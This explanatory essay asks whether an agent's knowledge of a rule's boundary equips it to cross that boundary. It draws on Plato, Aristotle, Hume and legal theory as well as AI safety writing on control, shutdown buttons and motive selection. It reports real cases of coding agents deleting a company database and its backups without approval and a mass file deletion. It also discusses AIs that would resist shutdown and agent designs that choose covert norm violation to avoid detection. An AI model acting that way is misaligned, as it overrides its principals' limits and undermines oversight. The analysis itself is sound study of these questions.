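# Whether knowing a rule's boundary is knowing how to cross it

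## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

According to the dual-use argument, the knowledge an agent needs to keep a rule is also the knowledge it would need to break the rule on purpose. Plato and Aristotle both remarked that a doctor's skill can be used to make people ill as well as to cure them. The argument has become more important in practice with artificial intelligence (AI), because companies now give long tasks to AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on a computer with little supervision. Engineers want such an agent to recognise a forbidden action before taking it. If that ability also equips the agent to seek out forbidden actions, then teaching it the rules more thoroughly also makes it better able to break them deliberately. Designers must then decide whether to accept that risk, rely on the agent's motives, or keep it from learning about the forbidden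 actions at all.

### Eight actions on a file server

Suppose a company asks a software agent to free space on a file server but forbids it to delete certain records. The agent has eight possible actions. Six are harmless, such as emptying a cache or compressing old logs. The other two would delete protected records. One is an explicit command to delete the invoice folder. The other is a script that cleans up temporary files but also follows a link from the temporary folder into the payroll archive.

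A breach is an action that the rule forbids, so the example contains two. The boundary is the division between those two actions and the six the rule permits. A breach predictor is whatever the agent uses to judge whether a given action would be a breach. It might be a list, a simulation of the server or the trained judgement of a neural network. In the example, a perfect breach predictor would flag both breaches and none of the six permitted actions. A predictor based only on the names of commands would flag the breach involving the invoices but miss the one involving the payroll archive.

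The example has a forerunner in *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which imagines a "softbot" told to bring disk use below 90 percent. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. The paper's remedy is a test inside the agent's planner, the part that assembles actions into a plan. The user states a condition that the agent may not disturb, for instance that every file is on disk or has a copy on tape. Before the planner adds an action, a function named "violation" computes when the action would make that condition false. If the condition has the form "P or Q" and the action makes P false, the function returns "not Q". For a command that removes paper.tex, it returns "paper.tex has no copy on tape". The planner can then copy the file to tape first, or drop the command and look for another way to free space.

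This function is a breach predictor that gives the exact circumstances in which an action becomes a breach. A safe planner uses the formula to prevent those circumstances, but a planner with the opposite aim could use it to bring them about. The test assumes, as Weld and Etzioni state, that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing but the agent changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. Each of these assumptions rarely holds for agents on real servers.

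A breach is deliberate if the agent aimed at it and accidental otherwise. If the agent runs the clean-up script to clear temporary files and doesn't know about the link, it breaches the rule by accident. If it runs the script to wipe the payroll archive, the breach is deliberate, even though the server loses the same files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a similar accident. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another.

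An agent aims at a breach if it picks an action it takes to be a breach, even if it wishes no harm and the action is only a means to some ordinary end. This makes real incidents hard to classify. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported on a coding agent, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6, that wiped the database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms. The company later recovered the data. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent chose the deletion on its own initiative to fix a mismatch in login credentials. Asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated, including one against destructive commands without the user's approval. The breach was deliberate if the agent predicted, when it chose the deletion, that it would break those rules, and accidental if it considered the rules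 only when questioned. The agent's explanation does not settle which, because a language model can work out afterwards which rules an action violated without having considered them beforehand.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which the system does not know that its outputs will lead to such harm. Classifying by knowledge and classifying by aim give different results when an agent foresees a breach as a side effect, does not seek it and goes ahead anyway. Shah and colleagues would class that as misalignment. Classified by aim, the breach is accidental, and a better breach predictor would do nothing to prevent it.

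### The argument and two answers to it

The dual-use argument has three premises.

1. To keep a rule reliably, an agent must predict which of its actions would breach it.
2. Such a prediction singles out the breaching actions.
3. An agent that can single out the breaching actions can choose them.

It follows that an agent that can reliably keep a rule can also break it on purpose. The second premise looks almost trivial in the file server example, because an agent that can see all eight actions and knows which six are harmless also knows which two are not. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, base a wider worry about AI systems on the same idea, that knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad.

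Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tried something close to the third premise on physical machines. They set two small humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, one of which brought a reward and the other a penalty. One robot stood in for a human who did not know which button brought the reward. The other acted as the human's assistant and had that information. About once a second, the assistant evaluated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and gave each predicted position a score that rose with distance from the wrong button.

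The assistant's behaviour then depended on one line of code, which set the score, *q*, that it maximised. With *q* = *q*(human), the human's score, the assistant waved her away from the wrong button and otherwise left her alone. With *q* = *q*(robot), its own score, it walked to the right button itself and ignored her. With *q* = −*q*(human), it pointed her away from the right button and did nothing if she was already heading for the wrong one. The code for prediction was the same in all three versions.

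The experiment supports the third premise for a machine with five ready-made options and a simple world to predict. In a larger space of actions, recognising that a given action breaks the rule may be much easier than knowing how to break it. The experimenters also changed the line themselves. Once the robot's aim had changed, its knowledge was enough to cause harm, but the experiment does not show how likely an aim is to change without someone's help.

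The motivational reply is that knowing the boundary does no harm in an agent that has no motive to use that knowledge for a breach. On this view, safety must rest on the agent's motives, and an agent that wants to preserve records is safer if it knows which commands would delete them.

Supporters of a third view, limitation, would make the agent safe by preventing it from modelling the domain where breaches occur, or from planning in it. An agent that never considers anything outside the temporary folder has no plan to destroy the payroll archive, even if its motives change.

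### Directing, limiting and opposing

The word "limitation" comes from a vocabulary that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed on the wiki Arbital. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways of getting good outcomes from an advanced AI. Designers direct an AI in a domain by getting it to want the right thing there. They limit it by getting it not to think or act there. They oppose it when they assume it would do wrong given the chance and try to stop it from succeeding.

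Arbital gives the example of an AI that suddenly gains access to the Internet. A directed AI uses the access for good, because it wants to and understands which actions have good results. A limited AI does nothing with it, because its programmers have not yet approved the Internet as something for it to think about. The programmers of an opposed AI keep its machine off the network and put its processors in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, in case it finds a way to transmit. On the file server, a directed agent recognizes both possible breaches but commits neither. A limited agent does not consider them. An opposed agent may try to delete the invoices, but the server denies it permission.

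Yudkowsky accepted safeguards that oppose the AI only as a fallback. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* argues that designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them and rely on it finding none, because the search may cover strategies they did not imagine. The page compares the fallback safeguards to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they do not plan for a meltdown to happen. Yudkowsky's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, last edited in 2017, adds that designers should immediately ask of every proposed safeguard how to keep it from setting the agent against them. With a shutdown button, for example, the AI should either want the button to exist and work as its operators intend, or not think about the button at all.

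Arbital treats neither option as easy. If designers add a clause to make the AI want the button, the AI may still want nobody to press it, since it cannot finish its task once it has shut down. An AI that learns about the world in general will probably come to represent the button, because the best explanation of what it observes includes the button.

The motivational reply relies on directing, and the third view amounts to limiting. The dual-use argument alone is not a reason to choose any of the three methods. But someone who accepts it, distrusts the agent's motives and cannot do without the agent's knowledge can only choose opposing. In practice, developers combine methods. Shah and colleagues put training for the right goals first, then monitoring and access control of the kind a company would use against an untrusted employee, which amounts to directing backed by opposing.

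### A formula for the disagreement

Supporters of these views disagree about several quantities at once, and a short formula keeps the quantities apart:

risk = *a* + *m* × *s* × *W*

Here *a* is the chance of an accidental breach, *m* is the chance that the agent comes to aim at a breach, *s* is its chance of success if it does, and *W* is how many times worse a deliberate breach is than an accidental one. The formula gives the expected harm, measured in units of one accidental breach. Accidents contribute *a*, and deliberate breaches contribute *m* × *s* × *W*. Because *s* already assumes that the agent aims at a breach, *m* × *s* is the correct probability of a deliberate breach even if motive and ability tend to go together.

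The product *m* × *s* has a long history in defence analysis. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the adage "threat = capability × intent" to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, who wrote of estimated capability and estimated intent. If either factor falls to zero, so does the threat. Singer was discussing disarmament and favoured handing weapons over to the United Nations, which would have reduced capability. Greenhough pointed out that the Cold War threat declined because intent disappeared with the fall of the Soviet Union.

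Assessments of AI systems now make the same division. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, separately estimates whether the model will attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed, since harm requires both. It excludes "honest mistakes", so it has no counterpart to *a*. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, divides its evidence more finely, into motive, which corresponds to *m*, and means and opportunity, which together make up *s*. Means are the harmful actions an agent could take, and opportunity is whether its attempts could get past the safeguards. Knowledge of the boundary belongs with means, so it is only one part of *s*. An agent with a perfect breach predictor but no permission to delete anything still has little chance of success.

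*W* is the hardest of the four to estimate. An agent trying to destroy the payroll archive can also go after the backups, pick a bad moment and cover its tracks, whereas an accident usually does none of this. Shah and colleagues offer some support for a large *W*, judging severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misalignment or misuse. They argue that testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. But their judgement combines how often each kind of failure happens with how bad it is, so it doesn't give a value for *W*. The gap between deliberate and accidental damage is also not always wide. The PocketOS agent erased the backups too, with no sign that it meant any harm.

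In these terms, the dual-use argument is that knowledge of the boundary raises *s*. The motivational reply is that designers can hold *m* near zero, which keeps the second term small even if *s* is high, unless *W* is enormous. Both sides grant that knowledge lowers *a*, since an agent that sees where the link leads will not run the clean-up script by mistake. Supporters of limitation give up part of that reduction to keep *s* low.

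The gain in *a* depends on the agent's predictions influencing its choices. The LessWrong post *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* separates consequence knowledge, whether a model can explain what an action would do, from consequence salience, how far that information influences what the model does. Its example is a person working on a live database, whose long experience has usually ruled out deleting it to get through a tedious task, so the person doesn't need to weigh the idea and reject it. An agent can have the knowledge without the salience, as may have happened in the PocketOS deletion. Where the predictions do influence the choices, more knowledge lowers the total risk if it reduces *a* by more than *m* × *W* times the rise in *s*, provided that learning about breaches leaves *m* and *W* unchanged.

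## The case that knowing the boundary supplies the means to cross it

Plato's *Hippias Minor* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1926) presents the dual-use argument as a puzzle about liars. Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who boasts of his skill in everything from astronomy to making sandals. Hippias holds that Homer portrayed Achilles as truthful and Odysseus as a liar, and that truthful men and liars are complete opposites. Socrates sets Homer aside, since nobody can ask him what he meant, and asks what a liar must be able to do.

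Hippias grants that liars have the power to deceive, that this power comes from intelligence, and that they know what they are doing. He also grants that a man who is ignorant and unable to speak falsely would not be a liar. Socrates then brings up a calculation, three times seven hundred. Hippias is an expert calculator and could give the right answer faster than anyone. He could also give a wrong answer every time he wished to, because he knows which answer to avoid, whereas an ignorant man who wanted to lie might say 2,100 by accident. So the person best able to speak truly about calculations is also best able to speak falsely about them. Socrates repeats the reasoning for geometry and astronomy, then challenges Hippias to name any branch of knowledge where it fails, and Hippias can't think of one.

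Socrates concludes that the truthful man and the liar are the same man, but he has not shown this. Hippias agreed that a liar must have the power to lie, but not that everyone with that power is a liar. An accountant who could falsify the books may never do so. The dual-use argument requires only the weaker claim Socrates makes about geometry, that if anyone is false about diagrams, it will be the good geometer.

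### How much knowledge helps

Knowledge helps a liar little in arithmetic. An ignorant man who answers with a random number between 1 and 10,000 will give the true answer, 2,100, only once in ten thousand tries, so he lies almost as reliably as Hippias. Knowledge helps much more when the target is rare. Two of the eight actions on the file server are breaches, so an agent that wants to destroy protected records but can't tell which actions would do it has a one in four chance if it picks at random. With a perfect breach predictor, it is certain to pick a breach.

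The same calculation works for any share of breaches, *p*. An agent that chooses at random breaches the rule by accident with probability *p*, and if it aims at a breach, it also succeeds with probability *p*. A perfect breach predictor cuts the first figure to 0 and raises the second to 1. In the formula for risk, the total goes from *p* + *m* × *p* × *W* to *m* × *W*. Knowledge therefore lowers the risk only if

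*m* × *W* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

For the file server, the right-hand side is one third. If only one action in a thousand were a breach, the right-hand side would be about 0.001. If a deliberate breach were also 100 times worse than an accident, knowing the boundary would do more harm than good once the chance of a bad motive passed about one in 100,000. The dual-use argument is therefore strongest where breaches are rare, because knowing the boundary then prevents few accidents and saves a saboteur a long search. Real agents do not choose at random, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

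### The guardian who can steal

In the first book of Plato's *Republic* (333e–334b), Socrates argues that a skilled guardian is also a skilled thief. Polemarchus has defined justice as helping friends and harming enemies, and has agreed that a just man is useful for keeping money safe. Socrates replies that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, that whoever can protect people from a disease is best at giving it to them unnoticed, and that a good guardian of an army is also good at stealing the enemy's plans. So if the just man is good at guarding money, he is good at stealing it too. Socrates suggests that Polemarchus learned this from Homer, who admired Odysseus's grandfather Autolycus for his thefts and false oaths. Polemarchus replies that he no longer knows what he meant.

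Blocking and hitting are separate physical skills, and a goalkeeper who stops most shots may be a poor striker. The guardian of money is a stronger parallel, because he has to know how a thief would get in, such as which lock is weak. But he needs this knowledge to stop other people. Someone who only has to avoid stealing the money himself must recognise when he is about to commit theft, and he can do that without knowing anything about locks. The parallel is therefore closer for a software agent that defends the payroll archive against intruders than for one that only has to leave it alone.

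### One account of health and disease

Plato's examples suggest that opposite uses of a skill go together, but they don't explain why. Aristotle gave a reason in *Metaphysics* (book Theta, chapter 2). He observed that a hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease, because medicine is a kind of knowledge. Knowledge consists in an account of what something is, and the same account explains both a thing and its privation, meaning its absence from something that could have had it. Blindness, for example, is the privation of sight in an animal, but a stone isn't blind because it could never have had sight.

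Aristotle often relied on the principle that knowledge of "counterparts", which include contraries such as health and disease, is the same. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) reconstructs the reasoning behind this principle. The definition of one counterpart contains the definition of the other, so one account is enough for both. On one ancient definition, health is a due measure of hot and wet elements in a living body, and disease is then a lack of that due measure in a living body. Someone who understands health needs only the idea of lacking it to understand disease.

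This dependence runs one way, since the definition of health does not mention disease. It comes from the definitions rather than from anything special about humans, so it should hold for machines too. For example, Weld and Etzioni's "violation" function derives breaches from the condition the user sets.

Scholars disagree about what the doctor's knowledge is a power to do. Charlotte Witt, Stephen Makin, Jonathan Beere and Kim Frost read Aristotle as saying that medicine is a single power to cause either of two opposite changes, healing and harming. This fits the comparison with the hot thing, which plainly has a power to change something else. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* argues instead that when doctors exercise their medical knowledge, they contemplate health or disease. The evidence is that Aristotle applied the same principle about counterparts to first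 philosophy, the study of being as such, which doesn't produce anything. If the principle holds there, it cannot be about production.

On the article's reading, a doctor's knowledge is only a partial cause of what happens to the patient. The doctor must also want one of the two results and work out how to produce it by connecting the general account of health to a particular treatment for a particular body. That deliberation starts from the account whether the doctor intends to cure or to kill. A doctor could even use the account to cause disease by working out which treatment the patient needs and withholding it.

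The choice between these readings affects how much Aristotle supports the dual-use argument. If medicine is itself a power to sicken, then anyone who teaches medicine gives students that power, and the argument's third premise, that an agent that can single out the breaching actions can choose them, needs little further support. If medicine supplies only the account, the student still has to work out what would produce disease in a given patient. This second reading gives the argument weaker support, but it still helps, because an agent that has the account needs less further work to produce health or disease. The account can therefore raise *s*, the chance that a deliberate attempt succeeds, without guaranteeing success.

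### Agents that can decide to break a norm

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots share an environment, reached a similar position through engineering. They call the environment's rules norms and enforce them in two ways. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes both with a model in which a system moves from state to state along paths. Regimentation makes the paths that violate a norm inaccessible, while sanctioning leaves them open but attaches a penalty.

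An administrator could regiment the file server by denying the agent permission to delete protected records. The agent would then get an error message if it tried to delete one, and it could obey the rule for years without representing it. But the administrator would still have to specify which records are protected, so regimentation only moves knowledge of the boundary from the agent to the environment.

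The "deliberative normative agents" of Castelfranchi, Jonker and colleagues (2001), a design that dates from a 1999 workshop, represent norms explicitly so that they can communicate them, adopt them and reason about them. An adopted norm becomes a meta-goal, a goal about the agent's own reasoning, and affects which goals the agent forms and pursues and which plans it makes and selects. The researchers wanted the agents to be able to violate norms as well as follow them, because they thought that "intelligent" violation could be useful.

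Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* (2013) that a rule is a norm only if agents can violate it, so a hard-wired inability to act does not count. He also held that a norm works through people recognising it as a norm. Someone who conforms by accident has not satisfied it, and someone who disobeys it may still acknowledge its authority. On this account, true obedience and deliberate violation both start from recognising the norm.

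A tutorial by Boella, Grossi and van der Torre quotes a 2005 version of the field's definition of a normative multi-agent system, in which "agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms". Later designs specify how an agent might make that decision. The agent in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) considers every plan, including those that violate norms. It gives each plan an overall utility based on the plan's actions and the norms it follows or violates, and uses these utilities to choose which one to pursue.

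Suppose such an agent values a full clean-up of the file server at 10 and a partial one at 6, and only a plan that deletes protected records achieves the full clean-up. If the penalty for deleting them is 3, that plan is worth 7 and the agent breaks the rule, but if the penalty is 5, it is worth 5 and the agent keeps the rule. In both cases the agent must recognize the plan as a breach before it can subtract the penalty. If it misses the breach, it will choose that plan whatever the penalty.

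*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to disobey as something designers should want. It gives the example of a robot guide dog whose owner tells it to cross because the pedestrian light is green. The dog sees a car running the red light and moves the other way. The paper defines disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm, and says that unintentional violations occur when the agent did not know there was a norm to consider. By that definition, only an agent that knows the norm can disobey it.

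Slavkovik and colleagues' method for deciding whether to disobey compares options in pairs, scoring how strongly the reasons support an option and how strongly they count against its rival. They apply it to an agent that is considering whether to post images for breast cancer awareness on a platform that bans them. The agent can obey, post the images quietly, or post them openly as a protest. Compared with obeying, open protest has 8 points for it and 3 against, so it is acceptable. Obeying has 4 points for it and 5 against, so protest wins the comparison outright. The numbers were chosen to illustrate the method, which Slavkovik and colleagues did not implement. When the agent compares open protest with quiet posting, the lower chance of detection adds 2 points in favour of posting quietly. The agent's knowledge of enforcement, as well as of the rule, can thus become a reason for a particular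 kind of violation.

This literature supports the dual-use argument less directly than it might seem. If a norm is by definition something agents can violate, the possibility of violation is not evidence about what knowledge adds. The designs are better evidence, because an agent must identify violations before it can weigh them. They also support the argument's first premise, that reliable rule-keeping requires prediction, but only for some environments. Regimentation works if someone can list the bad actions in advance, and Slavkovik and colleagues argue that an exhaustive list is possible only in small, controlled environments. Elsewhere, the agent must judge new cases for itself.

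Knowing the norm is also not enough to breach it deliberately. The agent needs the relevant facts about the server too, such as where the clean-up script's link leads.

### Are crafts a fair model for rules?

Most of the ancient examples are crafts such as medicine or arithmetic, and the second half of Plato's dialogue gives reason to doubt that keeping a rule is much like practising a craft. Socrates argues that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't help it, and that an archer who misses on purpose is better than one who misses by accident. Of two doctors who harm their patients, the one who does so deliberately knows more medicine. He then argues that if justice is a power or a kind of knowledge, the better soul does wrong voluntarily and the worse soul involuntarily, so anyone who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", must be the good man. Hippias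 refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he can't accept it either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* traces the unwelcome conclusion to the assumption that people act well or badly by exercising a *techne*, a teachable body of expert knowledge. Elsewhere Socrates doubts that virtue can be taught and denies that anyone does wrong willingly. Aristotle attacked the examples themselves in book Delta of the *Metaphysics*. He pointed out that someone who limps on purpose is only imitating a limp, and that someone who made himself lame on purpose would be worse off than someone lame by misfortune. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he added that one science covers both contraries but a state of character leads to only one of them, just as health leads only to healthy activity. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle’s Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*,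 likewise limits Aristotle's rational powers to the arts, including teaching, and argues that people exercise virtues of character differently.

These objections refute the claim that the good man is the best wrongdoer. They are weaker against the dual-use argument, because a just person still needs ordinary knowledge to act justly. An honest clerk has to know which command would delete the payroll archive. Good character affects whether the clerk wants to delete it, but a dishonest clerk could use the same knowledge to do so.

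A more serious problem for the argument is that a doctor's craft includes knowledge of causes, such as which substances bring on a fever, while knowing a rule may only mean being able to recognise violations. A bank clerk who can spot a forged signature, for example, may be unable to forge one. Medicine therefore supports the dual-use argument only to the extent that a breach predictor contains the same kind of causal knowledge.

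### Knowing the bad by negation

Aristotle himself did not treat the two uses of medicine as fully symmetrical. A doctor's account describes health directly, but disease only "by denial and removal". *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* explains that health is a single condition a doctor can define, while the innumerable ways a body can fall short of it have nothing else in common. Expertise in health would then give only a limited, indirect understanding of disease.

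But a limited understanding may be enough to do harm, because a healer has to restore one particular balance, while a poisoner can upset it in many ways.

Prohibitions also differ from medicine because they directly define what to avoid. "Do not delete protected records" specifies the breach, while the permitted actions, such as emptying a cache or compressing old logs, have little in common except that they don't delete protected records. By Aristotle's test, an agent that learns this rule knows the breach in its own right and the permitted actions by negation. His qualification therefore supports the dual-use argument when the rule is a prohibition.

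The order reverses if the rule is "delete only the files on this list, and do nothing else". The agent is now told directly what it may do, and it knows a breach only as anything outside that. It can follow this rule without learning that the payroll archive exists, but the rule also forbids it from compressing the old logs.

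## The case that knowledge is harmless without a motive

An agent that knows exactly which actions are breaches still has to choose one of them before it does any harm. Aristotle argued for this in book Theta, chapter 5 of the *Metaphysics*. When fire touches dry wood, the wood must burn, because fire has only one effect. Medicine is different because it covers both health and disease. If medical knowledge produced its effects automatically, it would make a patient healthy and ill at the same time, which is impossible. Something else must decide between the two, and Aristotle identified it as "desire or will".

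Later in the chapter, Aristotle makes the less reassuring claim that someone who has such a power, decisively wants one of its results and has a suitable object at hand must produce that result. He saw no need to add "if nothing external prevents it", because a power is the ability to act under certain conditions, and those conditions already exclude hindrances. An agent that knows how to delete the payroll archive but lacks permission does not have the power in this sense. If it has both, only its desires can prevent the deletion.

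Those desires may conflict. Aristotle argued that a person who wants to do two contrary things at once will not do both. An agent may likewise want both to free as much space as possible and to keep the records safe. The motivational reply allows that the agent may have something to gain from a breach, but it requires the wish to keep the rule to be stronger whenever the two wishes conflict.

Aristotle's argument shows that something must select one of the contraries, but in a machine this need not be the machine's own desire. One line of code made the selection in Vanderelst and Winfield's robots, and the user's request does so in an agent that does whatever its user asks. Such an agent could destroy payroll records for a dishonest clerk without any inclination of its own to destroy them. For the reply to hold, "motive" must therefore include anything that settles the agent's choice, even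 another person's instructions.

### Two-way knowledge and one-way character

Desires can change from day to day, so the motivational reply needs something steadier. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described justice as a state of character that disposes people to do what is just and to wish for it. He also argued that a science covers both of two opposites, while a state of character leads to only one. This is a problem for anyone who treats justice as a craft, but it helps the motivational reply. A safe agent would know both sides of the boundary and have a character that leads it to only one.

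A person can know how to break a rule without being inclined to break it. Since contraries are known together, a just person who understands justice can also recognise injustice without any tendency towards it. Pharmacists know the lethal doses of the drugs they sell, and most never use that knowledge to poison anyone.

This account describes what a reliable motive would be. A designer would still need to know how to produce one in a machine, and how to distinguish an agent that has it from one that has only behaved well so far.

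### Whether knowledge moves anyone

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume separated knowledge from motive more sharply than Aristotle did. He argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone can never be a motive. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the arithmetic only gives him the amount. Similarly, the prospect of pain or pleasure from something makes us want to avoid or obtain it, and reasoning about causes then finds what would bring it about. Hume wrote that "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it".

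In a later restatement, Hume wrote that facts that excite neither desire nor aversion are no motive to action, "whether known or unknown". For an agent with no interest in the payroll, the link from the temporary folder into the payroll archive is such a fact. Learning about it gives the agent no reason to run or avoid the clean-up script.

Philosophers now call the view that belief alone moves no one Humean, although *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* argues that Hume himself does not fit into the modern debates about it. This view gives the motivational reply its main premise, that no amount of knowledge about a boundary creates a wish to cross it. But Hume also held that beliefs redirect the desires we already have. If I want to do something only as a means to an end, I stop wanting to do it once I learn that it will not work. Likewise, an agent that wants free space gains a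 reason to delete the payroll archive when it learns that the archive is the largest folder on the server. An agent with an innocent goal can therefore acquire a motive to cross a boundary by learning that crossing it would serve that goal.

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates defended an opposing view, that anyone who learns what is good and bad will act on that knowledge, and Protagoras agreed. Socrates said that most people think of knowledge as a slave that passion, pleasure or fear can drag about.

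1. People say that a man does what he knows to be bad because pleasure overcomes him.
2. But they call a pleasure bad only when it leads to greater pain or costs them greater pleasures, so pleasure and pain are their only measures of good and bad.
3. "Pleasure" and "good" then name the same thing, and their explanation becomes that the man did evil, knowing it to be evil, because good overcame him. This is absurd unless it means that he accepted a greater evil in return for a lesser good.
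4. Such a trade is an error of measurement. Pleasures close at hand look bigger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do, and an art of measurement would correct the mistake.

On this account, the man in the *Hippias Minor* who does wrong voluntarily does not exist. Teaching an agent enough about good and bad would make it safe, and the dual-use argument would fail for that kind of knowledge.

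Knowing a rule's boundary is different from knowing what is good for oneself. An agent can learn from a list of protected records which deletions the company forbids, but not that those deletions are bad by the agent's own measure. It could measure its own good perfectly and still delete the payroll archive if the payroll had no part in that good. Hume also rejected the idea that measuring goods correctly determines which one a person chooses. He thought it no more contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater" than to prefer the greater. Socrates thought that no one who knew which good was greater could choose the lesser.

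### Two readers of one statute

Suppose a statute forbids employers to destroy payroll records and sets a fine of $5,000. Two employers understand it equally well. Each would save $8,000 in storage costs by destroying the records.

The first is the "bad man" that the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in *The Path of the Law* (1897). Holmes defined the law as predictions about what the courts will do. He advised students who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a bad man does, caring only about the material consequences. Such a man wants to stay out of jail and keep his money, so he has as much reason as a good man to find out where the law's limits are. But he sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. If destroying the records would only cost him $5,000, he destroys them, pays and keeps the other $3,000.

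Holmes used the bad man to keep legal questions apart from moral ones. He was not recommending the bad man's attitude, and he called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life."

The second employer comes from H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart objected that theories like Holmes's leave out people who follow a rule because it is the rule. His example was a "puzzled man" who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what that is. This employer treats the statute as a reason to keep the records, and the $3,000 does not change that decision.

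Shapiro (2006) explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that, on Hart's theory, people who accept a rule intend to conform to it, criticise others who don't, regard such criticism as legitimate and express it in words like "ought" and "wrong". They need not believe that the rule is morally right. Hart allowed that people may accept rules out of long-term self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do, though he thought a legal system most stable when people feel morally bound by it.

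The two employers know the same boundary but act differently, which supports the motivational reply. Their case also suggests why the reply is hard to verify. If the fine were $10,000, both would keep the records, and an inspector who checked only for compliance could not tell them apart. The software agent in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* reasons like the bad man, breaking a rule when the penalty is 3 and keeping it when the penalty is 5. A long record of compliance under the higher penalty would not show what it would do under the lower one.

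### Choosing motives for a machine

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the reply its best-known form for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he distinguished two ways to control a machine far more capable than people. The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains that capability control limits what the machine can do so that it poses no threat whatever its motives, while motivation selection tries to ensure that its motives are benevolent or at least not threatening. In the formula for risk, capability control lowers *s*, the chance that an attempted breach succeeds, and motivation selection lowers *m*, the chance that the agent aims at a breach.

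EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four methods from Bostrom's book. Designers can write down the goals, give the machine modest goals that keep it to a narrow role (domesticity), specify a procedure for working out the right goals (indirect normativity), or start from a mind with acceptable motives and make it more capable (augmentation). The EA Forum's list of capability control methods includes confining the machine, stunting its abilities, setting tripwires that detect dangerous behaviour, and offering incentives. Bostrom thus groups incentives with restrictions on what a machine can do. A fine works on the bad man in much the same way, by making a breach unprofitable without changing what he wants.

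Besides non-threatening motives, Yudkowsky wanted designers to aim for an AI that tolerates its safety measures, and that actively wants them if the designers know how to make it do so safely. If someone damaged the off-switch, an indifferent AI would carry on working, whereas one that wanted the switch to work would tell its programmers and, if nobody responded, try to repair it. Indifference becomes more dangerous if the AI can rewrite its own code because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, an AI with no interest in a safety measure in its code would tend to leave it out of its next version.

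An AI that protects its off-switch has to know how the switch could fail, so this knowledge makes the system safer. But Yudkowsky also saw a risk that an AI too eager to protect its off-switch might replace it with its own idea of what an off-switch should do. He therefore thought designers should in practice prioritize an AI that leaves its safety measures alone and has no incentive to change how they work.

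Arbital describes an extreme version of the reply, the "omnipotence test", which an AI passes if it would not cause a disaster after suddenly becoming all-knowing and all-powerful. Such an AI would be safe even though it knew every boundary and could cross any of them. In the formula, *s* would be 1, and safety would depend entirely on *m*.

Arbital's attempts to write suitable motives for an AI with a shutdown button suggest how hard it would be to remove every motive for interfering with shutdown. If designers make the AI want the button pressed whenever its operators want to press it, the AI gains a reason to stop them from wanting to. If designers make it want to shut down after a press, it may first build a second agent to finish its task. Each change removes one motive for interfering, but the unfinished task gives the AI another.

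### The genie that knows but doesn't care

The gap between knowing and wanting has so far been reassuring, but Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, used it as a warning in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Critics had argued that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would also understand what its programmers meant, so they could simply tell it to be friendly. Bensinger replied that understanding their wishes would not make it act on them. The programmers have to choose its goals while it is still too limited to work out what they really want. Once it can work that out, it has no reason to replace those goals.

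Another example from the same dispute is an AI that aims to make humans happy and plans to put them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes Yudkowsky's position as being that the AI would listen to people's protests and understand that its programmers now saw the goal as a mistake, but would carry on. A 2017 research agenda from Yudkowsky's institute compared this to humans, who do not suddenly come to abhor contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

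Readers still disagree about what Bensinger's essay meant. Some take its point to be that an AI may understand human values, and may even receive clear instructions, without caring about either. Matthew Barnett (2023) rejected this interpretation in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. On his reading, the genie cares intensely about the goal its programmers wrote and pursues it exactly, but doesn't care what they intended by it.

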